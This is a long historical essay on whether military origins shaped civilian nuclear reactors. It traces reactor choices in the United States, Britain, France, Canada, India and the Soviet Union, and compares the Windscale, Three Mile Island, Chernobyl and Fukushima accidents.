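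Light water reactors now make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors, and many of the countries that chose them never had a nuclear navy. South Korea ran both Canadian heavy water reactors and light water reactors, and based its later plants on light water. Its planners had experience of both and no stake in the American Navy's decision, but by then light water had more suppliers and a longer operating record than any competitor. A careful buyer at that stage should choose the leading design whether it leads on merit or because it is entrenched, so a late choice like South Korea's does not count against the Navy's influence.

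### The Army's microreactors

The American military is again ordering a kind of reactor that has almost no civilian market. In August 2026 the Army selected five companies to build microreactors, which are small enough to supply a single base. It plans to spend up to $2.2 billion over five years on more than 20 of them (Patel, 2026, *U.S. Army Mobilizes $2.2B Janus Program*). Antares Nuclear will build at Fort Bragg in North Carolina (World Nuclear News, 2026, *US Army selects five microreactor techs for deployment*). The other companies include Westinghouse and the naval reactor supplier BWXT (TechRadar, *Nuclear 'batteries' cost $110 million a piece, could last a decade*).

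The Army's microreactor programme has a commercial purpose that the Navy's submarine programme lacked. Wilden (2026), in *US Army selects 5 companies to deploy microreactors at military installations*, writes that the funding is meant to improve the commercial prospects of new nuclear technology as well as keep bases supplied with power. Rickover's office originally aimed to power ships, and utilities benefited later.

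Andres and Breetz had urged the Pentagon to do something like this in 2011, basing their argument on the theory of lock-in. They worried that private buyers would settle on small reactors that did not suit the military, which might need to transport them, for example. The Department of Energy was already planning to concentrate its first efforts on small light water reactors. If the Pentagon bought early, they argued, it could keep its preferred designs from being shut out. They noted that this reverses the usual story, since here the military would be stuck with a commercial standard.

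The new programme spreads its orders much more widely than the Navy did. If more than 20 reactors were divided evenly among five companies, each would receive about four orders. Duncan's figures show that a single naval model, the S5W, eventually powered 99 submarines. Four orders give a company some experience and a plant to show customers, but are unlikely to give it a lead that competitors can't close. Buying several designs could also help the Army learn which works best before committing to one, although later civilian buyers may have different priorities.

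The Army's reactor programme shows that military orders do not necessarily create civilian markets. Between 1954 and 1977 the Army built and operated eight compact reactors at remote sites from Alaska to Antarctica, including one on a barge in the Panama Canal Zone. No civilian industry in small reactors followed. Utilities were building ever larger plants because they expected size to reduce the cost of each kilowatt-hour. The Navy's technology spread partly because utilities wanted larger versions of it.

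Microreactors face the same difficulty. Andres and Breetz expected small reactors to produce more expensive electricity than large ones, except in places that depend on costly liquid fuel. TechRadar puts the cost of the Army's microreactors at about $110 million each and warns that uranium shortages could delay them. The head start would matter most if the Army later narrowed its orders to one or two designs and remote mines or other civilian customers then chose them because those designs already had a licence, a fuel supply and trained operators.

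## Britain, France and Canada: reactors with and without a weapons purpose

The American Navy wanted an engine, and its reactor made no material for bombs. In Britain and France, the first large reactors were built to make plutonium for nuclear weapons, and the first civilian power stations copied much of their design. Canada had a working reactor before either country but never built a bomb. It developed its own design, as expected if a sponsor's purpose continues to shape a technology. But Britain and France, which should then have kept the plutonium-making design, both eventually ordered American light water reactors.

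### Calder Hall and the stations that followed it

Calder Hall, in north-west England, began in late 1951 as a plan for a small pilot plant. The Ministry of Supply, which ran Britain's bomb project, called it PIPPA, for "Pressurised Pile for Producing Power and Plutonium" ("pile" was the early word for a reactor). According to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, the ministry dropped the pilot plant for a full-scale station in 1952, and the designers then changed the plans to favour plutonium over electricity. A report from the time, reprinted in The Engineer's *November 1955*, described the electricity as "a by-product in the production of plutonium".

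The same fuel, cooled by carbon dioxide gas, produced both heat and plutonium, but the best time to remove it depends on which product is wanted. A power company leaves fuel in the core for as long as it can, to get the most heat from it. The longer the fuel stays in, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs neutrons and turns into heavier isotopes, which make the plutonium less suitable for weapons. A bomb programme therefore removes the fuel early and leaves much of its energy unused.

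Queen Elizabeth II connected Calder Hall to the national grid on 17 October 1956, according to EBSCO's *First Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Opens*. The station's reactors used graphite to slow the neutrons, like the plutonium reactors at neighbouring Windscale, one of which caught fire a year later. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Calder Hall nuclear power station* gives the station's design life as 20 years, but it ran for 47 and closed in 2003.

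Britain planned a civilian nuclear programme before it had results from Calder Hall. Governments approved 17 nuclear stations between 1955 and 1979, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Delivering nuclear power* (2023). The first ten used the same type of reactor as Calder Hall, the Magnox, which is named after the magnesium alloy around its natural uranium fuel. The other seven used a successor, the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR).

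Britain's nuclear industry was for a time the most productive in the West. Chauty (1969), in *Énergie atomique et recherche scientifique*, a report to the French Senate, put Britain's nuclear output in 1968 at 28 billion kilowatt-hours, twice that of the United States and nine times that of France. If an early lead explains why light water reactors came to dominate, that lead was in orders, since gas-graphite reactors had produced far more electricity. Chauty expected the United States to overtake Britain soon because of the plants it had under construction.

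The AGR kept the graphite and the carbon dioxide but used enriched uranium. Enriched fuel can sit in steel casings, which absorb more neutrons than Magnox alloy but withstand more heat, so the gas leaves the core hotter and the turbines generate more electricity from it. British engineers had given up natural uranium, which the first reactors used because of the needs of the 1950s, and kept the parts of the design they knew best. The results were poor at first. In 1969 Britain expected four AGR stations to start up between 1972 and 1974, but some of the first AGRs had still not entered service at the end of 1979.

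### Why Britain turned to light water

Britain's move to light water reactors took three decisions in under six years. In July 1974 the government chose a British design, the steam generating heavy water reactor, which uses heavy water to slow the neutrons and ordinary water to carry off the heat. According to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament, the minister ruled out more orders for advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs) until the existing ones had proved themselves, and declined to commit to light water.

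In January 1978 the energy secretary, Tony Benn, cancelled the heavy water reactor and authorised two more AGR stations. He kept the pressurized water reactor only as an option for the early 1980s. Hansard (1978) records the argument that Britain had decades of experience with gas-cooled reactors, and that it would be "highly irresponsible" to write that off for a system the country had never developed to its own safety standards.

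Peter Rost, a Conservative member of Parliament, asked why Benn had not backed Rolls-Royce, whose subsidiary had many years of experience building pressurized water reactors in Britain. Benn replied that surely nobody wanted to base the country's power supply on reactors built for submarines. He added that Rolls-Royce accounted for 2 or 3 percent of the potential business and the boiler industry for 25 or 30 percent. So Britain had built light water reactors for its navy for years without its power industry adopting them. Nobody in Britain had paid to adapt the naval design for a power station, as the AEC did at Shippingport, or sold plants at a loss to win customers.

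The Conservatives won the 1979 election, and that December the new energy secretary, David Howell, announced that the next station should be a pressurized water reactor, built under licence from Westinghouse. Nine months earlier, there had been an accident at Three Mile Island, an American plant of the same type. According to Hansard (1979), Howell told doubters that 153 light water reactors were operating worldwide and another 180 were under construction. He said it would be "most unwise" for Britain to cut itself off from that experience.

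Benn and Howell both argued for the reactor with the most experience behind it, though Benn counted British experience and Howell counted experience worldwide. Their reasoning fits Arthur's model of increasing returns and explains how the American Navy's early orders could still affect a choice in London a quarter of a century later. In their statements, neither minister based the choice on Britain's need for weapons material.

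Howell expected the industry to order at least one station a year for ten years from 1982. Britain built only one, Sizewell B, which the government approved in 1987 and which began generating in 1995. The decision to change reactors had much less effect than its supporters or opponents expected.

### One French design, two purposes

France divided its nuclear work between two state bodies. The Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique (CEA), founded in October 1945, ran atomic research and answered to no ministry. Électricité de France (EDF), the state utility, took over the private electricity companies in 1946. In *The radiance of France*, the historian Hecht (1998) describes them as rival "technopolitical regimes", meaning that each built its own politics into its machines. The CEA's leaders wanted national glory and, increasingly, a bomb, while EDF's engineers wanted cheap power under public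 control.

In *Political Designs*, Hecht (2019) drew on interviews with about seventy engineers to reconstruct how the CEA's steering committee chose reactors that ran on natural uranium in 1951. France had plenty of natural uranium, and nobody would sell it enriched uranium. These reactors could also make plutonium for weapons. No French government had decided to build a bomb, but the committee set a target of 15 kilograms of plutonium within five years. It didn't state what the plutonium was for, though almost everyone present had the military use in mind.

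The committee then had to choose between graphite and heavy water. The CEA's research reactors used heavy water, and its physicists preferred it. The engineers objected that a heavy water factory would be complicated and expensive, whereas French firms already made graphite. One engineer also told Hecht that many of the people with experience of heavy water were Communists, and that choosing graphite made it easier to keep them away from a project that might supply a bomb.

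EDF joined late, as a junior partner. Its head of research suggested attaching a small generator to the first of the CEA's reactors at Marcoule, in southern France, and the CEA agreed as long as this did not interfere with making plutonium. The second reactor, G2, produced about 200 megawatts of heat and, at best, 25 megawatts of electricity. In 1955 EDF began to design its own reactor, EDF1. It had the same fuel, moderator and coolant as G2, and many of the same people worked on both.

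| | G2 (CEA, for plutonium) | EDF1 (EDF, for electricity) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | While running, so that fuel could come out within 250 days | With the reactor stopped, after the fuel had given as much heat as possible |
| Gas pressure | 15 bars, which was quicker to build | 25 bars, which needed less pumping |
| Fuel channels | Horizontal | Vertical, so that the gas rose naturally as it heated |
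| Heat exchangers | Outside the reactor building | Beside the core |
| Choice of contractors | The most advanced firm, whatever the cost | Competitive bids for each part |

This is a better test of how much military purpose matters than any comparison between countries, because so much else stayed the same. The purpose affected nearly everything an engineer could vary within the basic reactor type, but a new owner still redesigned the reactor for a different purpose within a few years.

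Some of the military features also turned out to have civilian uses. EDF's engineers had rejected refuelling during operation, which at G2 required a machine with 56 tons of metal and concrete around its lock chambers. By the mid-1960s they had adopted a version of it for their own reactors, because they had come to think it made a plant more economical to run.

The strongest French evidence for the LessWrong commenter's view is the history of the bomb itself. In late 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès-France, asked a group of officials which parts of the nuclear research were civilian and which were military. They told him that it would be impossible to tell for another three years, and he let the work continue. G2 was nearly finished when a later government ordered a bomb in April 1958. A few engineers and officials had thus created the option of a bomb years before any elected leader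 decided to build one. France exploded its first weapon, made with plutonium from Marcoule, on 13 February 1960. Hecht concludes that the reactors were one of the most powerful arguments for the bomb but did not make it inevitable.

### The switch of 1969

EDF built a series of gas-graphite stations in the 1960s while its interest in American reactors grew. Chauty told the Senate that French policy had for years rested on the dogma that gas-graphite reactors were the best way to make electricity, when in fact they were particularly good at making plutonium for the nuclear deterrent. Coudé du Foresto, Armengaud and colleagues (1970) were more careful in *Rapport d'information*, the report of a Senate inquiry in which Chauty also took part. They thought EDF had first chosen these reactors partly because the army needed plutonium, but also because natural uranium was the only practicable fuel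 at the time.

By 1970 that constraint had gone. The AEC told the senators that it was ready to promise a long-term supply of enriched fuel at the American price. France had its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, but it made highly enriched uranium for weapons and was unsuited to making cheap fuel for power stations. EDF therefore could not get its fuel from the bomb programme, as American utilities had.

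Most experts who spoke to the inquiry put the running costs of gas-graphite stations about 10 percent above those of light water stations. Light water plants were also 10 to 20 percent cheaper to build. Thirteen years earlier, Project Size-Up had ranked gas-graphite ahead of light water. Some of that reversal may reflect real improvement, but the newer figures have weaknesses. American manufacturers had been selling plants below cost, and according to a review of Hecht's book in Books and Culture, EDF used cost calculations against the CEA in their contest. But EDF would have to run the plants it built, so it had good reason to get the comparison right.

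Charles de Gaulle, who had wanted France to rely on its own technology, died in November 1970, after France had already decided to switch from gas-graphite reactors to ones fuelled with enriched uranium. His death therefore cannot have caused the switch, although Cowan's history links the two. In December 1967 the government approved a gas-graphite station at Fessenheim, in Alsace. It reversed that decision on 23 July 1968 because of the extra cost, while de Gaulle was still president. He resigned in April 1969. On 13 November 1969 his successor, Georges Pompidou, chaired the council that told EDF to begin building large stations fuelled with enriched uranium, and in September 1970 EDF announced that Fessenheim would have a pressurized water reactor.

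De Gaulle's departure may still have mattered. ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, records that he preferred gas-graphite reactors and Pompidou preferred pressurized water ones. It also records that EDF announced its change of reactor just before an accident at a gas-graphite plant in 1969, so the accident did not cause the switch. Coudé du Foresto and colleagues judged that gas-graphite had stopped being economic in about 1964 and that France should have dropped it by 1965 or 1966. They blamed the delay on the wish for independence and on the CEA's hopes for an improved, ring-shaped fuel. If they were right, France kept the inherited design for three to five years too long, a delay that mattered but was short compared with the life of a power station.

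France could also have chosen heavy water reactors, which would have let it go on using its own uranium. In late 1968 it signed an agreement that gave it access to Canada's technical data. But its own experimental heavy water plant, at Brennilis in Brittany, had been out of service since August 1968, and in 1969 the government's advisers recommended only further study. By July 1970, American manufacturers had sold 126 light water reactors, 24 of them abroad. Because American firms had already paid for the mistakes, the senators urged France to copy the licensed plans exactly.

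France followed the plans at first and later made the technology its own. Large-scale building began after the oil crisis of 1973, and by the end of the century the country had 58 pressurized water reactors, according to the École de Paris du management. France has thus come to rely on nuclear electricity more than any other country, using a reactor that its own weapons programme did nothing to develop.

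### Canada and heavy water

Cowan's description of Canada as having no interest in nuclear weapons is true only in the sense that Canada never tried to build its own. In 1942 the British government moved its nuclear laboratory from Cambridge to Montreal to work more closely with the American bomb project. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Canada's historical role in developing nuclear weapons* (2012) describes the laboratory's first reactor, ZEEP, as part of an effort to make plutonium for the Allies' bombs. ZEEP started up at Chalk River, Ontario, in September 1945, days after the war ended, and was the first working reactor outside the United States.

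ZEEP used natural uranium and heavy water. The Nuclear Museum explains that natural uranium let the physicists avoid the cost and difficulty of enrichment. Canada had both materials, with uranium from a mine near Great Bear Lake and heavy water from a company in British Columbia that made it for the American bomb project. A larger reactor, NRX, followed in 1947. These reactors were the basis for CANDU, the Canadian power reactor, which holds its natural uranium fuel in tubes and uses heavy water to slow the neutrons and carry off the heat.

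The military connection continued after the war. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Chalk River had a laboratory that extracted plutonium until 1954, and between 1959 and 1964 Canada sent the United States used fuel containing about 252 kilograms of plutonium, which went into the American weapons programme's stocks. That is nearly 17 times the French committee's first target. Toronto Metropolitan University gives almost the same quantity but dates the sales from 1955 to 1976. The commission's dates are more likely to be right, because Canada decided in 1965 to export nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and the commission has inherited responsibility for enforcing that policy.

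Canada's reactor design therefore had a military past, but Canada kept it after giving up any military use for it. France built a bomb and dropped the reactor design that had supplied the plutonium. Whether a design lasted did not depend on whether its country had a weapons programme.

### How much the bomb explains

Britain, France and Canada all began with natural uranium. A purely civilian programme in 1950 would have had to do the same, because it would have lacked enriched fuel, and it would therefore also have used graphite or heavy water. The need for plutonium explains the funding, the urgency and the design details of reactors such as Calder Hall and G2. Without it, Britain and France would probably have built large reactors several years later, when they might have been able to buy enriched fuel.

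France was still approving gas-graphite stations 15 years after the CEA's plan, and Britain was still ordering a modified version, the AGR, more than 20 years after Calder Hall opened. This supports the version of the claim in which a technology's origin gives one design a head start. But that head start was limited to each country, and once enriched fuel was on sale and foreign buyers had ordered hundreds of light water reactors, it helped less than access to the larger pool of experience with those reactors.

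Military backing also cannot explain which reactor type succeeded commercially, because several types had it. The United States adopted the design of Canada's NRX, a heavy water reactor, for its plutonium plants at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to Toronto Metropolitan University. Heavy water reactors therefore had large military orders in the United States, as graphite reactors did, but American utilities never bought many heavy water reactors.

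### CIRUS and the Indian test

In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor modelled on NRX. The United States provided the heavy water, and the reactor became known as CIRUS, from the initials of the countries involved. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. It then extracted plutonium from the used fuel for its first nuclear test, in May 1974. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, but Canada rejected that description and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

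CIRUS was a close copy of a reactor that wartime scientists had designed with plutonium in mind, so one could take it as proof that a military origin eventually affects how a technology is used. The design did make the diversion easier, because a reactor that runs on natural uranium does not need a foreign enrichment plant. A supplier therefore has less to withhold if it objects to how the owner uses the plutonium. French officials valued natural uranium for the same independence.

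Canada had the original reactor that India's CIRUS copied. It sold plutonium from Chalk River for American bombs, then stopped those sales while its power industry went on using heavy water. India received CIRUS under a promise of peaceful use and used it to make a bomb. The outcomes differed because of what each government wanted and who controlled the used fuel. In 1974 India had the used fuel, a plant to extract the plutonium, and no foreign inspectors at CIRUS.

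## Reactor accidents and military ancestry

If a reactor's military origin has any lasting effect, it seems likely to be on safety. A government can choose what to do with a reactor's plutonium, as India did at CIRUS, but how the reactor behaves when its cooling water boils depends on its design. The Soviet RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, is the usual example, because its forerunners made plutonium for bombs.

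### The RBMK and its forerunners

An RBMK uses graphite to slow the neutrons and ordinary water to carry off the heat. The water boils in more than 1,600 separate tubes. La Radioactivité's *RBMK reactors*, a French reference page, traces this arrangement to the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford. Soviet engineers designed the RBMK between 1964 and 1966. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, it resembles the reactors that made Soviet plutonium at Zheleznogorsk and Seversk, although those produced much less heat for their size. No other type of power reactor combines graphite with water cooling.

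The combination matters because water both slows neutrons and absorbs some of them. In a light water reactor, water is the only moderator. If it boils, the steam slows far fewer neutrons, fewer nuclei split, and the power falls. In an RBMK, the graphite does most of the slowing, so the water mainly absorbs neutrons. When the water boils, it absorbs fewer neutrons while the graphite keeps slowing them, so more nuclei split. The extra heat then boils more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "voids" are steam bubbles.

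The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) reports that in a core under normal refuelling, each extra percentage point of steam raised the reactivity by 0.0002 to 0.00025. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. At zero the reaction is steady, and at 0.001 each generation of neutrons is about 0.1 percent larger than the last.

Most neutrons appear the instant a nucleus splits, but in such a core about 0.5 percent appear later, some after many seconds. As long as reactivity stays below 0.005, the chain reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, which gives the control system time to act. Above that limit, power can multiply many times within a second. Dividing 0.005 by INSAG-7's figures for the reactivity added by steam shows that an increase of 20 to 25 percentage points in steam could reach the limit if nothing offset it. Losing all the water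 would have added four to five times the limit in reactivity. The emergency rods took 18 seconds to enter the core fully.

With fresh fuel, however, the same reactor had a negative void coefficient. The first load came with fixed absorbers, which the designers allowed operators to remove as the fuel burned. Removing them raised the coefficient. Keeping more absorbers in the core would have required more highly enriched, and so more expensive, fuel. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported that some analysts suspected the authorities of knowingly giving up some safety to save on running costs.

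After the accident, engineers added up to 90 absorbers to each remaining RBMK and raised the fuel enrichment to 2.4 percent, but kept the graphite and water. So the plutonium reactors explain why the RBMK combined the two materials, but the size of the void coefficient also depended on how much the Soviet Union was willing to spend on fuel.

### What happened at Chernobyl

On the night of 25–26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing a safety measure. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need more than 60 seconds to reach full speed (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2016). Engineers hoped that a turbine could drive the cooling pumps in the meantime as it slowed down.

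The test procedure required 700 megawatts of heat. After about 11 hours at half power, the output collapsed to 30 megawatts, and the operators could raise it only to 200. They had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to compensate for a buildup in the core of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, but they still went ahead with the test.

The operators did not know that withdrawing the rods made the void coefficient larger. Withdrawing them also exposed a fault in the rods. Below its absorbing section, each rod had a length of graphite, which kept water out of the space the absorber had left. When a rod was fully out, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod started down, the graphite displaced this water, which had been absorbing neutrons. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin by strengthening the chain reaction at the bottom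 of the core.

INSAG-7 concludes that this effect was probably decisive, though it could not establish what started the power surge. It suggests that the slowing pumps contributed by letting more water boil. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, disputed this in Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that the flow had fallen by only 10 percent in 36 seconds and that the automatic controls had coped. Dyatlov went to prison for the accident and had reason to blame the design, but he based his objection on power records that the Soviet Union had already given to the IAEA.

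At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators, and the IAEA's advisers largely accepted their account. By 1992 the advisers had dropped several of the charges. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling. The advisers still criticized the operators for changing the test on the spot and for leaving too few control rods in the core. But the computer that calculated the rod margin was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The operators also thought the minimum margin was meant to help them balance the power across the core, and did not know that it protected against a runaway reaction.

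The designers had known for three years that inserting the rods could raise the power, which staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered in 1983. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but made none. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also exposed weaknesses in this type of reactor, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know the accident's cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the authorities suppressed what they knew and kept it even from the operators. That fits the Leningrad accident well, but INSAG-7 describes neglect more than concealment in the case of the rods, since the chief designer did warn the other plants.

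The reactor also had no containment building, the strong shell that surrounds most light water reactors. The compartment around its core could withstand the steam from two burst tubes. If more than two burst at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and tear open all the other tubes.

### Plutonium or factories?

The historian Sonja Schmid explains the choice of the RBMK differently in *Producing Power* (2015). Soviet planners had already adopted a pressurized water reactor, the VVER. In 1965 only one Soviet factory could make the VVER's steel pressure vessel to the required standard, and the resulting delays threatened the whole nuclear programme. Builders could assemble an RBMK mostly on site, with parts from other industries, so the country could build both types at once.

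In a review of the book, Wellerstein (2017) adds that the RBMK could switch to making plutonium if the state needed it, and that planners thought they had to omit a containment dome to keep costs down. In *From “Inherently Safe” to “Proliferation Resistant”* (2021), however, Schmid argues that the RBMK was expensive, but that the authorities had several sensible reasons to approve it.

Military work still played a part. The RBMK's designers could offer a second reactor quickly because they had long experience with plutonium reactors, the kind of head start that Arthur's model describes. But the planners needed a second reactor because factory capacity was short, which had nothing to do with bombs. The option of making plutonium for weapons seems to have been mainly a selling point, since no public evidence shows that any RBMK was used that way.

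The VVER is a useful comparison because the Soviet Union built it in the same years as the RBMK. *Soviet Energy Technologies* records that the first 440-megawatt version started up in 1971 and that the Soviet Union exported the model to eastern Europe and Finland. The VVER is a pressurized water reactor, a type that also powered Soviet submarines. Both of the country's main power reactors therefore had military relatives, but only the RBMK had the dangerous void coefficient. The early VVERs also lacked a full containment building, though Finland insisted on one for those it bought. The lack of one at Chernobyl therefore had more to do with what Soviet authorities required than with the RBMK's ancestry.

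Secrecy is a better argument for military influence. Wellerstein describes a rivalry between the weapons ministry, whose engineers designed reactors, and the power ministry, whose staff ran most of the plants. Operators carried great responsibility, but the designers did not trust them with every detail, and some details were military secrets. A civilian industry can thus inherit secrecy as well as reactor designs from a weapons programme. It is hard to say how much of the secrecy came from the weapons programme, because the Soviet state also concealed accidents that had no connection with weapons. INSAG-7 also blames weak regulators and pressure to meet production targets, which were common across Soviet industry.

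Schmid (2011) argues that Chernobyl was not a disaster waiting to happen, and that it occurred despite continuing efforts to improve design, training and communication. This is hard to reconcile with the history of the control rods. Engineers improved later RBMKs in other ways, but left the fault in the rods in place after they had identified it.

### From a submarine core to a large power station

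Light water reactors inherited a different problem. The compact core that fitted a submarine's narrow hull has a high power density, meaning that each litre produces a lot of heat, and pressurized water reactors for electricity keep this feature. According to La Radioactivité, an RBMK's core is 20 times as bulky as a pressurized water reactor's. A dense core works well as long as water flows through it. If the flow stops, the core has little material to absorb the heat and can start to melt within hours, whereas a large mass of graphite warms up slowly.

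A reactor remains dangerous after it is shut down because the fragments of split nuclei keep decaying and releasing heat. This decay heat is about 6 percent of full power just after shutdown, 1 percent after an hour and half a percent after a day. A submarine reactor that produces 70 megawatts of heat at full power therefore gives off about 4 megawatts just after shutdown, while a power station reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts gives off about 180. An hour later, the power station reactor still gives off 30 megawatts.

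A larger core is also harder to cool because it has less surface area relative to its volume. At the same power density, the larger core has about 43 times the volume of the smaller one but only about 12 times the surface area, so each square metre of its surface would have to shed three and a half times as much heat. A small core may cool itself well enough to survive, but a large one depends on pumps, pipes and an emergency supply of water.

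In the late 1960s, American utilities were ordering plants of up to 1,000 megawatts of electricity, although operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. According to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, manufacturers did not enlarge their containment buildings in proportion. The NRC also reports that between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent.

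In the summer of 1966, the AEC's independent safety advisers asked what would happen if the core of a large reactor melted. They were reviewing plans for new plants at Dresden, in Illinois, and Indian Point, in New York. Walker (1992) recounts in *Containing the Atom* that neither General Electric nor Westinghouse had a proven way to stop a melted core. The advisers drafted a letter calling for two years of vigorous research. The AEC's commissioners asked them to withhold it, partly because they feared the public would misunderstand it, and set up a task force instead. In October 1967 the task force found that molten fuel could break through the containment if the emergency cooling failed, so from then on public safety depended mainly on that cooling.

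Nobody had properly tested emergency cooling for reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a model core electrically, let its water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The model was a poor imitation of a real reactor, since its core was 9 inches long and a power reactor's is 144 inches. But the result contradicted the methods engineers used to predict such accidents.

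The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded in 1969, called the rules vague and meaningless, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 led to revised rules. Researchers in Idaho finally ran a large test with a working nuclear core in December 1978, when the AEC no longer existed. The water reached the fuel, which stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. By then, utilities had been running large plants for about ten years.

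### Did the Navy's record breed overconfidence?

The test reactor was late partly because the AEC had moved money away from it. In *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, Rofer (2015) blames Milton Shaw, a Rickover protégé who had worked on Shippingport and became head of the AEC's reactor development in 1964. From about 1968, Shaw concentrated resources on a sodium-cooled breeder reactor. Safety research at the national laboratories shrank and later ended, as did work on other designs, including Oak Ridge's molten salt reactor. Rofer suggests that a decade of trouble-free operation at Shippingport and in the Navy made further safety research look unnecessary.

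The NRC's history confirms that the AEC diverted money from light water safety to the breeder over the objections of its safety advisers and regulatory staff. The evidence about motive is much weaker. Rofer, who worked in the Los Alamos reactor division that closed during this reorganization, relied on public sources and quotes no statement by Shaw that the naval record had settled the matter. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called the breeder "a priority national goal", so Shaw had reason to move the money regardless of what he thought of the Navy's record.

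Rofer also argues that continued research could have prevented the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, since both reactors lost their cooling water. That goes too far, because the tests that the AEC delayed were mainly about a large pipe breaking. At Three Mile Island, the water escaped through a small valve, and the emergency cooling worked until the operators cut it back. At Fukushima, a tsunami knocked out the power supply. A larger programme might also have studied small leaks and power failures, but nobody can know whether utilities would have acted on the results.

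### Four accidents compared

| Accident | Design ancestry | Main cause | Containment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | Built to make plutonium; graphite, cooled by air | Staff heated the graphite to release energy stored in it, and the fuel caught fire | None, though chimney filters caught part of the release | Ban on local milk; later estimates of 100 to 240 cancers |
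| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | Pressurized water, from the naval programme | A valve stuck open, and operators misread the signs and reduced the cooling | Full building, which held | About half the core melted; no detectable deaths |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | RBMK, from plutonium reactors | Unstable core, faulty rods and an improvised test | Partial, and too weak | About 30 deaths within months; perhaps thousands in the long term |
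| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | Boiling water, mainly from civilian work | An earthquake and tsunami cut off power for cooling | Small steel vessels, which leaked | Three cores melted; about 2,300 deaths linked to the evacuation |

Military ancestry is a poor guide to the outcomes in this table. The accident at Three Mile Island did the least harm, although its reactor had the most direct link to the Navy. Fukushima's boiling water reactors had a weaker link, and the accident there did much more harm. Windscale is the clearest case of a military purpose affecting safety. Its builders wanted plutonium quickly and cooled the reactor by blowing air through it and out of a chimney, so radioactive material from the fire could escape directly outside. Calder Hall, next door, also made plutonium, but it kept its cooling gas in a closed circuit.

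Containment explains more than military ancestry does about how much radioactivity these accidents released. At Three Mile Island, a large part of the core melted inside a strong containment building, and little radioactivity escaped. Chernobyl had no such building, and the explosion exposed the core to the air. No navy or weapons programme determined whether a civilian plant had one. Regulators and buyers could require one for any design, as Finland did.

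After Three Mile Island, NRC staff paid more attention to severe accidents and human error, but according to the foreword to INSAG-7, the Soviet Union had still not acted on the lessons of that accident by 1986. In a 2016 interview with East European Film Bulletin, *Sonja Schmid on Chernobyl*, Schmid says that people explained Chernobyl and Fukushima in the same order, blaming first the operators, then the design and the regulators. They accused the Chernobyl operators of breaking the rules and the Fukushima operators of following them too strictly. Schmid argues that none of these explanations is enough on its own, which fits the evidence on Chernobyl. The void coefficient and the rods made the explosion possible, the operators brought the reactor into the one state where both were at their worst, and weak regulation had left the faults uncorrected.

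### How much the safety records can prove

Nuclear power is among the safest sources of electricity, measured by deaths per unit produced. The research site Our World in Data estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear, compared with about 25 for coal and 3 for gas, mostly from air pollution. A 1,000-megawatt plant takes about six weeks at full power to produce a terawatt-hour. The nuclear figure counts 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Chernobyl's toll is contested. Some writers give about 56 deaths so far, though an article republished by TRANSCEND Media Service treats that number as open to dispute. A United Nations group projected up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed. Using 4,000 instead of 433 would raise the nuclear figure to about 0.07, still far below gas.

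These averages provide little evidence about design ancestry, because light water reactors generated most of the electricity and one evacuation caused most of the deaths in the estimate.

The US Navy reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Two of its nuclear submarines sank in the 1960s, but neither loss led to a known release from a damaged core. The Soviet navy used the same general type of reactor and had a much worse record. In 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its cooling water at sea, and eight men died of radiation within weeks. In 1985 a reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok and killed ten. The US Army also had a fatal accident in 1961, when a control rod came out too far at a small reactor in Idaho and the explosion killed three men. Rickover's strict training and inspection are a more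 likely explanation for the US Navy's record than military sponsorship or the pressurized-water design.

Even the Navy's record of no meltdowns in 7,000 reactor-years is weaker evidence than it seems. American commercial light water plants have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would expect 1.4 meltdowns, with about a one in four chance of none.

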